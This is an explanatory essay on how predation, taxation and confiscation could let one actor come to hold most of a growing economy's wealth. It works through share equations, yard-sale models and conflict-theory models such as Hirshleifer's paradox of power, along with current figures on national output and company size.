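# Predation and appropriation as routes to dominating a growing economy

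## Producing, taking, and what it means to dominate an economy

A person, company or state can grow richer by producing goods and services or by taking what others have produced. Economists have studied production and trade in great detail, but research on taking is sparser and scattered across the economics of conflict, the history of empires and the study of dictatorship. This research bears on whether an actor that takes faster than the economy grows could end up with most of what everyone creates.

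In an economy of fixed size, every successful theft raises the thief's share, but in a growing economy the thief also has to keep pace with victims who go on producing. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). If wealth grows about as fast as output, anyone who lived by taking alone would have to add roughly 3 percent a year to their holdings just to keep their position relative to everyone else.

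### Making goods and taking them

Production means using resources to make goods or services, for one's own use or for exchange. Predation means using resources to take, by force, threat or fraud, what others have made or hold. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto made much the same distinction when he wrote that people direct their efforts either to producing and transforming goods or "to the appropriation of goods produced by others". The American economist Jack Hirshleifer built a theory of conflict on this distinction in *The Dark Side of the Force*. He argued that production and exchange increase a society's total wealth, while predation only transfers wealth, less whatever the struggle uses up.

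Producing and taking both require skill and equipment, but tilling land takes different skills from capturing and holding it. Even people who would rather never fight have to divide their resources between producing and fighting, because a crop is worth planting only if the grower can expect to keep it. Hirshleifer complained that economists had mostly ignored this side of economic life. He pointed out that the words "crime", "war" and "politics" do not appear in the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, the standard English textbook of the early twentieth century.

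Few actors live by taking alone. Grossman and Kim (1996), in *Predation and production*, name professional thieves, and the Vikings and the Mongols at some stages of their histories, as apparently pure predators. Most others mix taking with producing, and economists have built formal models of how they choose the mix. Grossman and Kim also quote Adam Smith's remark that an industrious, and therefore wealthy, nation is the most likely to be attacked by its neighbors. So growth raises the reward for predation as well as the amount a predator must take to keep up.

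### Border cases

Appropriation is a wider term than predation. It means gaining control of resources without the holder's free consent or without paying their value, and it includes predation, confiscation by law and the seizure of things nobody has claimed. Conquest is the easy case: an army takes a province by force, and that is predation. (If the conqueror then drains the marshes and builds a port, that part is production.)

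Taxation is harder to classify as producing or taking. Governments enforce every tax by threat, and Hirshleifer counts tax collectors among the adversaries who operate "under color of law". But most governments give something back. Suppose a ruler collects 30 from a village and spends it on wells and courts that the villagers value at 30. The villagers have in effect been forced to buy them, and the ruler is no richer. If he spends 5 on the village and keeps 25, he has taken 25. Only the part of a tax that never comes back to the people who paid it matters for a question about shares.

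A decree that nationalizes a mine without compensation transfers it as completely as an army could. This is also appropriation, and it differs from predation only in that the taker acts under the law in force. That difference is small when the ruler writes the law himself. If the state pays the mine's full value, the owner loses the choice of whether to sell but loses no wealth, and nobody's share of wealth changes.

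On these definitions, a monopolist who charges 10 for a medicine that costs 2 to make is engaged in exchange, though on poor terms for the buyers, because they consent and get something worth at least 10 to them. People can reasonably dispute how free that consent is when the alternative is illness, and no definition will settle it. The case is clearer if the seller keeps the monopoly by sabotaging competitors, which is one of Hirshleifer's examples of conflict without violence, along with lawsuits and strikes.

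Someone who fences an empty island appropriates it without preying on anyone. The claimant's share of all owned wealth rises and nobody else's holdings fall, so the claim looks just like production in the accounts, even though it created no land. But land claimed as empty is often already occupied, and taking land from the people who hold it is predation. British colonists did this in Australia, which they treated as belonging to no one while Aboriginal peoples were living there.

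### Wealth, share and the power to keep

People who say that conquest or theft "pays" may mean that the taker's absolute wealth rises, that its share of the economy's total wealth rises, or that it gains the power to keep that share. These outcomes don't always occur together.

A raider might hold 10 in an economy of 100, produce nothing, and take 0.2 from its neighbors in a year while production raises the total by 3.1 percent. It would then have 10.2 out of 103.1, so it would be richer, but its share would have slipped from 10 percent to about 9.9 percent. The opposite can happen in a destructive war. If the fighting cuts the total from 100 to 60 and leaves the raider with 9, the raider is poorer but its share has risen to 15 percent. A warlord might accept that outcome if he cares more about commanding his neighbors than about living well.

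Keeping a share of an economy is a separate problem from taking it. A taker has to pay soldiers and officials, some of whom steal from it, and its subjects may revolt. Its heirs divide the estate or sell it. Dominance here therefore means holding more than half of an economy's wealth or income and being able to keep it. A conqueror who holds 60 percent for one season and then loses it does not meet this definition.

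The threshold of one half is partly a convention. Its appeal is that an actor above it is richer than all the others combined. An actor with 30 percent might still get its way against a hundred small, quarrelling rivals. Wealth is also different from political control, since a government can command a country's army while owning only a modest part of the country's wealth. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, treats great wealth as one of several routes to political power and seizing institutions as another, and argues that each makes the other easier.

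### A baseline in which shares never change

A model of growth without taking gives a baseline for judging how taking changes shares. In 2014 the computer scientist Paul Christiano described a deliberately simple one, though he did not think it fitted the historical record. In his model, actors use this year's resources to produce next year's, and whoever controls the resources also controls what they produce. Suppose an actor holds *w* out of a total *W*, and everyone reinvests everything at the same growth rate *g*. A year later the actor holds *w*(1 + *g*) out of *W*(1 + *g*), so its share is still *w*/*W*. An actor that starts with 1 percent will still have 1 percent after the economy has doubled many times.

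Shares change in this model only when some people are more patient than others. Those who consume part of their resources fall behind those who reinvest, until the most patient hold nearly everything and shares stop changing again. The process is slow. If a patient investor starts with 1 percent of all resources and its holdings grow by 3 percent a year, while everyone else's grow by 1 percent, the investor needs about 234 years to hold half.

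Accidents don't change shares of wealth much. If the world economy grows by 2 percent a year but 1 percent of everything burns down, net growth is 1 percent and shares stay the same. If some people profit by luck from what others lose, then being in a position to profit is a kind of asset. Someone with a tenth of the world's wealth can also own a tenth of those positions, and on average win back what they lose.

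Historically, though, no dynasty of patient savers has come to own the world, and knowing who was rich a thousand years ago is of little help in predicting who is rich today. Christiano argues that this is mostly because people have been the most important resource in any economy, and nobody who controls resources today can really control the people of tomorrow. He gives four reasons.

Christiano measures control over resources by the purposes they serve, not by who legally owns them, so control can shift as values change between generations. If 1 percent of people now living share some set of aims, nothing guarantees that 1 percent of the next generation will. Parents and teachers influence children's values, but human nature and the chance events of each life also influence them a great deal.

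Christiano estimated that a person who owns 1 percent of the world's capital collects only about 0.3 percent of the world's product, because most income goes to wages. 80,000 Hours puts labor's share of world output nearer to half, which would raise the figure to about 0.5 percent, still well short of 1 percent. How fast this weakens the owner's position depends on what workers do with their pay. The owner's share of capital falls if workers save and buy capital, but not if they spend everything on living. Even then, their spending directs a large part of what the economy makes. Slaveholders closed the gap between their share of capital and their share of income through predation, by taking the worker's product along with the return on the land.

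Governments also tax large fortunes or confiscate them outright, so that owning 1 percent of everything now gives no firm title to 1 percent later. And owners die. They have to leave their wealth to heirs or managers, who rarely want quite the same things, and with each handover the resources drift a little further from the original purpose. Over the 234 years in the example above, a family fortune would pass through perhaps eight or nine generations. (Christiano's reason for raising all this was to suggest that machine intelligence might remove most of these obstacles.)

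Predation violates the baseline's central assumption, that whoever controls a resource controls what it produces. A farmer may own the field, the seed and the plough and still lose the harvest to an armed raider. An actor can therefore gain share without being more patient or more productive than others. But if everyone stole from everyone else in proportion to what they already held, shares would not change, because the thefts would cancel out, much as the lucky gains do in Christiano's model. Shares change when one actor is better at taking or defending than one would expect from its wealth alone.

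Confiscation, one of the four reasons great fortunes have not lasted, complicates the idea of predation as a route to dominance, because it is a form of appropriation that has worked against the largest owners. A predator's wealth can be confiscated like anyone else's, perhaps more easily, since a ruler who has shown that property rights can be ignored can hardly rely on his own. Predators also die, and they need other people to do most of their taking.

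### How dispersed economic weight is today

By the usual measures, no country is close to producing half of the world's output. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), using the IMF's October forecasts, puts US output in 2026 at $32.64 trillion, out of a world total of just over $128 trillion. That is about 25.5 percent, slightly above the quarter that 80,000 Hours had said no country reached. China comes next with $21.55 trillion, or about 17 percent, so the two combined would still produce less than half.

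These figures convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates, so a stronger dollar raises the American share even if Americans produce nothing more and take nothing from anyone. Economists often adjust for local prices instead, a method called purchasing-power parity. On that basis, Statistics Times' *projected world gdp ranking* instead puts China first in 2026 with 19.8 percent and the United States second with 14.5 percent. Market rates are probably the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, while purchasing-power parity is probably the better guide to how many workers or soldiers it can pay at home.

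Companies are far smaller. Amazon became the world's largest company by revenue in Fortune's (2026) ranking, with sales of more than $700 billion in 2025. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put world output that year at $118.2 trillion, so Amazon's revenue was equal to about 0.6 percent of it. Revenue overstates Amazon's share, because it includes everything the company paid its suppliers, and a country's output does not count such purchases twice. Profit understates a company's share, because it leaves out wages. Alphabet, the most profitable company on the list, earned $132 billion, or about 0.1 percent of world output. The 500 largest companies together took in $43.1 trillion, which Fortune describes as more than a third of world GDP, so a merger of all of them would not reach half, even measured by revenue.

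Apple was worth $5.08 trillion on November 20, 2026, the most of any American company, according to CNA's *Nvidia's share slide knocks it below Alphabet in valuation*. That is about 4 percent of a year's world output, but the comparison means very little because market value is a stock of wealth, while output is a yearly flow of income. The proper comparison is with the world's total wealth, which is several times larger than a year's output.

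Similar caution applies to the national figures, because a country's output belongs to households, companies and several levels of government, which want different things and often work against one another. The American share of 25.5 percent is the combined income of more than 300 million people, and no single actor decides how to use it.

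## The arithmetic of taking in a growing economy

When nobody steals and everyone reinvests at the same rate, shares of wealth never change. The seemingly obvious claim that a thief who wants half of all wealth must take faster than the economy grows has three possible meanings, which lead to very different results. The thief could seize a larger fraction of other people's wealth each year than the growth rate, the yearly haul could grow faster than output, or the thief's own fortune could grow faster than total wealth. The calculations below are original unless a work is named as their source. They treat growth and taking as continuous and ignore the likelihood that people produce less when they expect to be robbed.

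### Taking a fixed fraction of what others hold

As in the baseline without taking, an actor holds *w* out of a total *W* and everyone's wealth grows at the rate *g*. Call the actor's share *s*. Each year it now also seizes a fraction *p* of what everyone else holds, and a fraction *d* of its own holdings leaks back to them, for instance as soldiers' pay. The actor's wealth then changes each year by

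*g* × *w* + *p* × (*W* − *w*) − *d* × *w*.

Dividing by *W* turns this into *g* × *s* + *p* × (1 − *s*) − *d* × *s*. But the total is growing as well, which dilutes the actor's share by *g* × *s*, so the two growth terms cancel:

yearly change in share = *p* × (1 − *s*) − *d* × *s*.

Suppose the actor starts with 20 out of 100, and growth of 3 percent raises this to 20.6 out of 103. It then seizes 3 percent of the 82.4 that others hold, or about 2.47, and loses 1 percent of its own 20.6, or about 0.21. It ends the year with 22.87 out of 103, which is 22.2 percent. The equation gives the same rise of 2.2 percentage points.

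The actor's share stops changing when its yearly takings equal its yearly leakage, which happens at *s* = *p*/(*p* + *d*). If *p* is 3 percent and *d* is 1 percent, the actor ends up with 75 percent of all wealth, whether the economy is stagnant or growing by 10 percent a year. The final share is more than half whenever *p* is larger than *d*. For example, an actor that seizes 1 percent a year and leaks half a percent reaches two thirds. An actor that seizes 5 percent a year and leaks 10 percent levels off at a third, even if the economy grows by only 3 percent a year.

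The gap between the current share and the final one also shrinks fairly quickly, at the rate *p* + *d*. At 3 and 1 percent, it halves about every 17 years, and an actor that starts with 1 percent of all wealth holds half after about 27 years. This speed depends on the very generous assumption that such an actor can seize almost 3 percent of all the wealth in the economy in its first year, or about three times what it already owns. A few conquerors may have managed that, but an ordinary robber with 1 percent of a country's wealth could not.

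Physicists and mathematicians have found a related result in "yard-sale" models, in which pairs of people repeatedly bet a fraction of the poorer one's wealth on a coin toss. Even with fair coins, one person eventually holds nearly everything, because the poor stake a larger part of what they have. Liu, Lubbers and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation of a generalized asset exchange model with economic growth*, added exponential growth to such a model. When they distributed the new wealth in proportion to existing wealth, shares evolved exactly as they would have without growth. When they tilted the distribution even slightly toward poorer people, the concentration stopped and everyone's wealth grew.

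*Does a rising tide lift all boats?* (Kohlrausch and Gonçalves, 2026) models growth that is proportional on average but varies at random from person to person. Faster average growth lowered inequality, except where the rules gave the poorer side of each bet almost no protection. Inequality probably fell because the random gains and losses became smaller relative to the growing total. So growth cancels out of the share equation only if the taker's wealth grows as fast as everyone else's.

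### A raider who produces nothing

Many raiders don't meet that condition. Suppose the actor's holdings earn nothing, as with a hoard of silver, while everyone else's wealth still grows at *g*. The whole economy then grows at *g* × (1 − *s*), and the actor's share loses that much to dilution:

yearly change in share = *p* × (1 − *s*) − *d* × *s* − *g* × *s* × (1 − *s*).

Without leakage, the raider's share settles at *p*/*g* if *p* is smaller than *g*. For example, a raider who takes 1 percent a year from people whose wealth grows by 3 percent ends up with a third. If *p* is at least as large as *g*, the raider eventually gets everything, though by then little production is left. The simple rule about taking faster than the economy grows is therefore correct in this case, as long as *g* is the growth rate of the victims' own wealth.

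With the earlier figures of 3 percent for seizure and 1 percent for leakage, an idle raider's share of total wealth settles at about 57 percent instead of 75 if its victims' wealth grows by 3 percent a year. The whole economy then grows by only 1.3 percent a year. If the victims' wealth grows by 10 percent a year, the raider's share rises no higher than 26 percent. High growth therefore protects against a predator only if the predator cannot invest its loot productively.

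The political economist Alex Coram has worked out a richer version in which both sides choose their effort. In Coram (2006), in *An asymmetric dynamic struggle between pirates and producers*, a producer's stock of goods *x* changes each year by

*k* × *x* − *u* − *c* × (*v*/(*u* + *b*))^*a* × *x*.

Here *k* is the producer's productivity, *u* is what it spends on guards, *b* is the fortification it bought at the start, and *v* is what the pirate spends on raiding. The last term is the loot. If raiding and total defense are equal, the pirate takes a fraction *c* of the producer's stock each year. Because *a* is less than 1, doubling the ratio of raiding to defense less than doubles the loot. The pirate produces nothing, so its stock grows by the loot minus *v*.

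Coram fully solved the case where *k* equals *c*. Raiding and total defense then stay equal, so the pirate takes what production adds, and the cost of guarding shrinks the producer's stock toward zero. This resembles the idle raider whose *p* equals *g*. The stock also shrinks if *k* is smaller than *c*. But the pirate never raids so hard that the producer runs out, because it gains more by leaving goods in place early and taking more later. Coram calls this farming the producer.

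If *k* is high enough, the producer grows despite the raids and spends more on defense. Beyond some level of productivity, the pirate may raid less and end up poorer than it would with a less productive victim. A larger initial stock does not deter the pirate in the same way, because guarding and raiding then rise together. The model tracks amounts of goods instead of shares, and it relies on the strong assumptions that both players fix their plans at the outset for a limited period and that the producer never steals back.

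In *Predatory equilibria* (Wittenberg 2022), the taker does better when the victim is more productive. Two players divide their wealth between producing and claiming. Either can claim any of the output, and whatever each gets becomes their wealth in the next period. As in the share equation, the overall growth rate drops out, and the long-run division depends only on the players' relative productivity and skill at claiming. For example, a lord might be four times as effective at claiming as his peasant, with a fairly weak link between claiming effort and results. Wittenberg's formula then gives the lord about 72 percent of all wealth if the peasant is four times as productive as he is, and about 88 percent if the peasant is a hundred times as productive.

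Wittenberg and Coram reach different conclusions because they differ on whether the victim can turn its productivity into protection. Wittenberg's peasant cannot put anything out of the lord's reach, so each good harvest gives the lord the means to make his next claim. Coram's producer keeps what the pirate fails to carry off, so it has more worth guarding as its productivity rises.

### Taking limited by capacity

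The yearly haul may depend more on the taker's capacity than on how much there is to take, because raiders can carry only so much and a tax office can audit only so many estates. Suppose the haul starts at a fraction *f* of the economy's total wealth and grows at the rate *h*, while total wealth grows at *g*. After *t* years, the yearly haul is a fraction *f* × e^((*h* − *g*)*t*) of total wealth. If none of the loot is lost and it grows at *g* once taken, the taker's share of total wealth rises by the same amount that year.

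When *h* is below *g*, each year's haul adds less to the share than the one before. However long the taking continues, these additions total at most *f*/(*g* − *h*). With *f* at 0.5 percent, *g* at 3 percent and *h* at 1 percent, the limit is 0.5/2 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points. An actor that began with 1 percent would approach but never exceed 26 percent, and half of the gain would come in the first 35 years. To get from 1 percent to one half with the same initial haul, its capacity would have to grow by at least about 2 percent a year.

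When *h* equals *g*, the haul adds half a percentage point every year. The actor holds half after 98 years and everything after 198. If *h* is 4 percent the actor reaches half in about 68 years. So here the comparison with economic growth does matter, but the rate to compare is the growth of the taker's capacity. (If economic growth itself kept accelerating, any constant *h* would eventually fall behind it.)

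Leakage reduces the actor's share much more in this case than when the actor takes a fixed fraction. If the actor with *h* at 1 percent also loses 1 percent of its holdings each year, its share peaks at about 13 percent after 67 years and then declines toward zero, because its hauls shrink relative to the economy while the leak stays proportional to its holdings. Even an actor whose capacity keeps pace with the economy now approaches but never exceeds a share of *f*/*d*, which is 50 percent with these numbers.

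The taker's share of a growing economy also depends on what it does with the loot. John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, traced the beginnings of British foreign investment to the treasure that Francis Drake stole from Spain in 1580. Keynes calculated that £40,000 growing at 3¼ percent a year would roughly match the £4 billion that Britain held abroad in 1930. (Over 350 years it comes to about £2.9 billion, which is close enough for his purpose.) If the economy grows by 3 percent a year, a stolen sum that sits in a vault loses half its share every 23 years. If the taker invests the sum and it grows faster than the economy, the taker's share rises, but that increase comes from investing well, and an honest merchant who invested the same sum at the same return would gain just as much.

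### Growing with a constant lead

In the remaining case, the actor's fortune grows a fixed number of percentage points faster than the economy. With a lead of 3 points, a share of 1 percent grows by 3 percent a year and reaches 50 percent after about 130 years. This takes equally long whether the actor gets its lead by inventing things or by robbing people, though the two methods require very different actions.

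If the whole lead comes from taking, the actor must take an amount equal to 3 percent of its own wealth each year. That is 0.03 × *s*/(1 − *s*) of everyone else's wealth, where *s* is the actor's share of the total. This fraction is tiny for a small actor but climbs steeply as the actor grows, because it has to take more and others have less. If the actor only has to grow 3 points faster than everyone else, rather than 3 points faster than the whole economy (which includes the actor), the fraction falls to 0.03 × *s*, which never exceeds 3 percent.

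| Actor's share of all wealth | Yearly seizure needed to grow 3 points faster than the whole economy | Yearly seizure needed to grow 3 points faster than everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% of others' wealth | 0.03% of others' wealth |
| 50% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 27% | 2.7% |

The lead over everyone else takes somewhat longer to produce dominance, about 153 years from a share of 1 percent. It is also more believable, since it requires only that the power to take grows in proportion to what the taker already has. A ruler who can pay for twice as many soldiers collects twice as much tribute, as long as enough people are left to pay it.

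Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, derived an equation of this form. They tilted the coin in the yard-sale model toward the richer player, by more the larger the difference in wealth, and added a tax whose proceeds they distributed among everyone. Total wealth was constant. In the notation used here, with *z* for the strength of the rich player's advantage and the tax as the leakage *d*, the richest player's share follows

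yearly change in share = *s* × (*z* × (1 − *s*) − *d*).

If the advantage *z* is larger than the leakage *d*, the share settles at 1 − *d*/*z*. Otherwise it falls to zero, so a small actor can never grow its share. With an advantage of 3 percent and leakage of 1 percent, the richest player ends up with two thirds and needs about 264 years to get from 1 percent to half. A player ends up with more than half only if the advantage is more than twice the leakage. This condition is stricter than the one for taking a fixed fraction, where *p* only has to exceed *d*.

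Power could also grow faster or slower than wealth. *Self-similar Inequality Dynamics in Biased Competition for a Conserved Resource* (Bartolucci and Bauermann, 2026) simulates agents who meet in pairs and compete for a fixed stock of a resource. The richer agent takes an amount that depends on the difference between the two agents' holdings, each raised to an exponent α, and any agent whose holdings reach zero drops out. At any moment, agents above a critical size grow and those below it shrink. That size keeps rising, so an agent that was once well above it can later fall below it and start to shrink.

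The critical size rises as a power of time when α is below 1, meaning that advantage grows more slowly than holdings, and exponentially when α equals 1. When α is above 1, the critical size becomes infinite at a finite time, by which a vanishing fraction of the agents holds everything. In this model the losers never recover anything and the resource never grows, so the dates mean little for a real economy. But the model suggests that the outcome depends heavily on whether doubling a taker's wealth less than doubles or more than doubles its power to take.

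### When part of the loot is lost

A taker can gain less than the victim loses, as when armies burn crops or thieves sell goods for less than they are worth. *Inequality and Growth* (2023) models two players who can both produce and appropriate. It calls the share of seized wealth that reaches the taker the "salvage ratio" and treats the rest as a pure loss.

Suppose half of whatever the actor seizes is lost, and return to the case where it takes 3 percent of others' wealth a year and leaks 1 percent of its own. The actor now gains only 1.5 percent of others' wealth, but the other 1.5 percent disappears from the total, which raises the share of anyone who did not lose it. The share equation becomes

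yearly change in share = *p* × (1 − *s*) × (0.5 + 0.5 × *s*) − *d* × *s*.

Setting this to zero gives a final share of about 72 percent, only slightly below the 75 percent without waste. Even if the actor destroys everything it seizes, it still ends up with two thirds of all wealth, because its own holdings keep growing while it ruins everyone else's. In that case the equation is the same as the one Boghosian and colleagues found, with *p* in place of *z*.

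| Part of the loot destroyed | Final share | Years from a 1% share to half | Growth of the whole economy at the start | Growth once the share has settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 27 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Half | 72% | 46 | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| All | 67% | 264 | about 0% | 2.0% |

So waste does little to keep an actor from eventually holding a dominant share of the economy. It delays that outcome and leaves the economy smaller than it would otherwise have been.

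Waste can still reduce the share indirectly, by making theft less attractive. In *Inequality and Growth*, each player compares the value of a unit of seized wealth with what it takes to seize it, and both can give up appropriation if the salvage ratio is low enough. Waste is also more serious for the idle raider, because the raider's existing holdings don't grow.

### Which numbers matter

The most obvious requirement is an estimate of *p*, in the right units. Historical records of tribute and taxation usually give a fraction of yearly income, whereas *p* is a fraction of wealth. If wealth is five times a year's output, a conqueror who takes 30 percent of output is taking 6 percent of wealth. He may also be unable to take that much for long. *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim 1995) models two dynasties, one of which can prey on the other. While the predator dynasty is relatively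 poor, its prey tolerates the losses, and the predator gains on it from generation to generation. Eventually property becomes so insecure that the prey fortifies enough to stop the raids. A seizure rate measured in the first years of a conquest may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate fifty years later.

Leakage matters as much as seizure in all these equations, but people have studied it far less. Berman, Peters and Adamou (2016) give one indication of its size in *Far from equilibrium*. They modeled American households whose wealth grows by an average of 2.1 percent a year, with random fluctuations. Each household pays in the same fixed fraction of its wealth and receives an equal part of the proceeds. For a very rich household, that fraction nearly equals *d*. They then looked for the fraction that best reproduced actual wealth shares from 1917 to 2012.

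Smoothed over ten years, the rate peaked at about 2 percent a year. Since the mid-1980s it has been negative, meaning a net movement of wealth from poorer to richer households, and when it is negative, shares in the model never settle. The rate combines taxes, rents, wages and everything else that moves wealth around, so it does not measure theft. Even at the peak rate, shares would have needed about 50 years to settle. Few conquerors have had that long, so the share an actor reached may be well below the long-run share implied by its *p* and *d*.

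The share of loot that is wasted mainly affects how fast the taker gains and how fast the economy grows. How wealth affects the power to take matters more, and is probably harder to measure. If power stays fixed while the economy grows, a taker's share levels off or, with any leakage, eventually shrinks. If the loot from each conquest funds a larger one, the share can keep rising from a very small start, as long as the advantage from wealth exceeds the leakage.

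## Models of conflict between producers who can also fight

The share equations took the seizure rate *p* as given. In practice it depends on how hard the taker fights, how hard its victims resist, and how much production both give up to fight. Economists who study conflict model these as choices. Each actor divides limited resources between producing and fighting, and expects its rivals to do the same. In the best-known models, fighting usually narrows the gap between rich and poor.

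### From effort to results

These models need a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning or its share of the spoils. The inputs work against each other, unlike labor and machines in an ordinary production function, and Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, treat this as the defining feature of conflict. They apply such formulas to armies, lawsuits and lobbying, and think Trygve Haavelmo was probably the first economist to use one, in 1954.

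In the most common version, the ratio form, side A spends *F*_A on fighting, side B spends *F*_B, and A gets the fraction

*F*_A^*m* / (*F*_A^*m* + *F*_B^*m*).

Only the ratio of the two efforts matters, so 20 against 10 gives the same result as 2,000 against 1,000. The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of the conflict, or how strongly a lead in effort affects the result. A side that makes twice its rival's effort gets 59 percent if *m* is 0.5, 67 percent if *m* is 1, and 94 percent if *m* is 4. If *m* is 0, effort makes no difference and each side gets half. If *m* is very high, the side that makes slightly more effort gets nearly everything.

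Wittenberg, in *To Prey or Not to Prey?* (2008), suggests that more sophisticated weapons raise decisiveness, while a strong belief in equality and difficulty in storing and moving wealth lower it. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that economists usually assume an *m* of at most 1, because higher values can leave a model without a pair of effort levels that neither side wants to change. This assumption excludes the values at which a rich side gains most from its wealth.

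### The paradox of power

One of the basic questions of conflict theory, according to Hirshleifer, is whether fighting makes the rich richer and the poor poorer. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), he answered that the poorer side often improves its relative position, because it gains more from fighting than from producing.

Suppose two sides hold 100 and 50 units of resources. Each unit can make one unit of goods or one unit of fighting effort. All the goods go into a common pool, which the sides split in proportion to their fighting effort (*m* = 1). If both spend 30 on fighting, they produce 90 and get 45 each. If one side spends 31 instead, the pool shrinks to 89, but that side gets 31/61 of it, or about 45.2. Both sides have a reason to keep spending more until each spends 37.5, where one more unit of fighting would leave a side with slightly less.

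Output has fallen from 150 to 75, and each side gets 37.5. Both would have been better off if nobody had fought, but the richer side has lost much more. It started with two thirds of all resources and ends with half of all income.

The two sides choose the same fighting effort because they face the same trade-off. Each extra unit of fighting removes one unit from the shared pool and brings the same gain in share, whichever side spends it. The richer side's extra wealth goes entirely into production, where its rival can claim half of it. The poorer side spends three quarters of its resources on fighting, compared with three eighths for the richer side.

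When the two sides hold 130 and 20, the poorer side would still like to spend 37.5 on fighting but has only 20, so it spends everything on fighting and produces nothing. The richer side's best response is to spend about 35 on fighting and produce 95. The poorer side gets about 35 of this output, well above the 20 it started with, and the richer side is left with 60.

Hirshleifer relied on simulations, and Wittenberg later solved the model exactly. His equations imply that, with *m* at 1, incomes become equal whenever one side is at most three times as rich as the other. Beyond that point, the poorer side's share of income is the square root of its share of resources. For example, a side with 1 percent of the resources gets 10 percent of the income. So the poorer side always gains relative to the richer one, however poor it is. (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) took this prediction into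 the laboratory.)

The result relies heavily on the common pool. With the ratio form, a side that produces everything but spends nothing on fighting gets nothing if its rival fights at all, and few real producers are that exposed.

### When the richer side gains

Once the poorer side has committed all its resources to fighting, it cannot respond when its rival grows richer, so the equalizing effect weakens. At *m* = 1, this only moves the richer side back toward its original share. The richer side can end up with more than that share only if the conflict is also decisive.

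| Resources of each side | Decisiveness | Spent on fighting | Income of each side | Poorer side's share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 0.5 | 25 and 25 | 50 and 50 | 33%, then 50% |
| 100 and 50 | 1 | 37.5 and 37.5 | 37.5 and 37.5 | 33%, then 50% |
| 100 and 50 | 4 | 58 and 50 | 27 and 15 | 33%, then 35% |
| 130 and 20 | 0.5 | 25 and 20 | 55 and 50 | 13%, then 47% |
| 130 and 20 | 1 | 35 and 20 | 60 and 35 | 13%, then 37% |
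| 130 and 20 | 4 | 35 and 20 | 86 and 9 | 13%, then 9% |

The richer side gains relative to the poorer one only if *m* is above 3 and its lead is large enough. If *m* is 4, it has to be at least about 2.2 times as rich as its rival, which is why the side with 100 still loses a little ground to the side with 50.

Small gains can add up if the sides fight repeatedly. Suppose each side's income becomes its resources for the next round. With *m* at 1, a side that starts with 99 percent of the resources falls to 90 percent, then 68, then 50. With *m* at 4, a side that starts with 87 percent rises to 91 percent and eventually to more than 99. But a side that starts below about 69 percent falls back to equality. So highly decisive conflict can produce dominance, but in this model only for a side that already has well over half the resources.

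Economic growth cancels out here, as it did in the simplest share equation, as long as both sides' resources grow by the same factor between rounds. But fighting affects whether there is any growth. When both sides still produce, they lose a combined fraction *m*/(*m* + 1) of their potential output to fighting, which is half at *m* = 1 and 80 percent at *m* = 4. At *m* = 1, production would have to double their resources each round to keep the total from shrinking.

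A side can also gain by fighting more efficiently. Suppose the side with 50 gets four times as much out of each unit of effort as the side with 100, perhaps because it has better weapons. If *m* is 1, it spends 25 on fighting while its rival spends 50. It gets two thirds of the output, although it started with only a third of the resources. It would get the same share if the sides had started equal.

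Being better at producing has the opposite effect. Suppose both sides have 100 units of resources, and one can make four units of goods from each unit while the other can make only one. The productive side gives up more goods for each unit it uses to fight, so it puts about 42 units into fighting, while its rival puts in about 83. The productive side makes about 233 of the 250 units of goods but gets only about 83. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue more generally that conflict can easily reverse the usual relation between productivity and income.

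As long as both sides still produce something, a side gets more than half of the income whenever its lead in fighting efficiency is greater than its lead in productivity, regardless of its starting wealth. Specialized skill in appropriation is therefore a more plausible source of dominance than wealth alone, at least when conflict is not very decisive. But the skill has to stay exclusive, because if the rival copies the weapons, each side's share returns to half.

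### Guarding what one has made

In Hirshleifer's model, fighters use the same effort to take from others and to protect what they have. Grossman and Kim separate the two, so producers can spend resources on guards or fortifications without attacking anyone. This greatly changes how much a predator can take.

In one example, a farmer has 100 units of resources and a raider has 10. The farmer hires guards first, and the raider then decides whether to raid or to produce goods of its own. The split of the farmer's output again follows the ratio form with *m* at 1, but the raider's own output is now safe. If a unit of raiding is a tenth as effective as a unit of guarding and the farmer puts a little over 9 units into guards, the first unit of raiding brings in less than the raider could make by working. The raider therefore gives up raiding, and the farmer keeps almost 91.

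If raiding is as effective as guarding, the farmer would have to give up half of everything to be completely safe. The farmer does better to spend about 23 on guards, lose another 23 to the raider and keep 54. The raider more than doubles its wealth. This is roughly what Hirshleifer's model would predict, so the equalizing effect depends on defenders having no advantage over attackers.

Complete safety costs the same fraction of the farmer's wealth however rich the farmer becomes. In this example, growth attracts no additional raiding if the farmer's spending on guards keeps up with it. (Adam Smith's rich and frequently attacked nation would then be one that had neglected its defenses.)

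In *Producers and Predators* (1998), Herschel Grossman lets each person choose to be a producer or a predator, and lets producers guard their output. The number of predators depends on the technology of predation, how unequal people's resources are, and whether producers decide about guarding individually or collectively. A farmer who hires one more guard has almost no effect on how many people in the district become robbers, so he has no reason to consider that effect. A village deciding for all its farmers can take it into account.

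### Fighting over land

The cumulativity of conquest is the degree to which conquered resources add to the conqueror's own and can support further conquest. For example, a raider who takes only this year's harvest leaves the farmer with the field, whereas taking the field gives the raider more to fight with next year and the farmer less.

In Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), rivals fight over the resource base itself. Hirshleifer uses "anarchy" to mean a system in which people can seize and defend resources without any authority above them. Such a system can be orderly. A version published as a book chapter (1996) gives examples ranging from Chicago's gangs under Prohibition to miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush.

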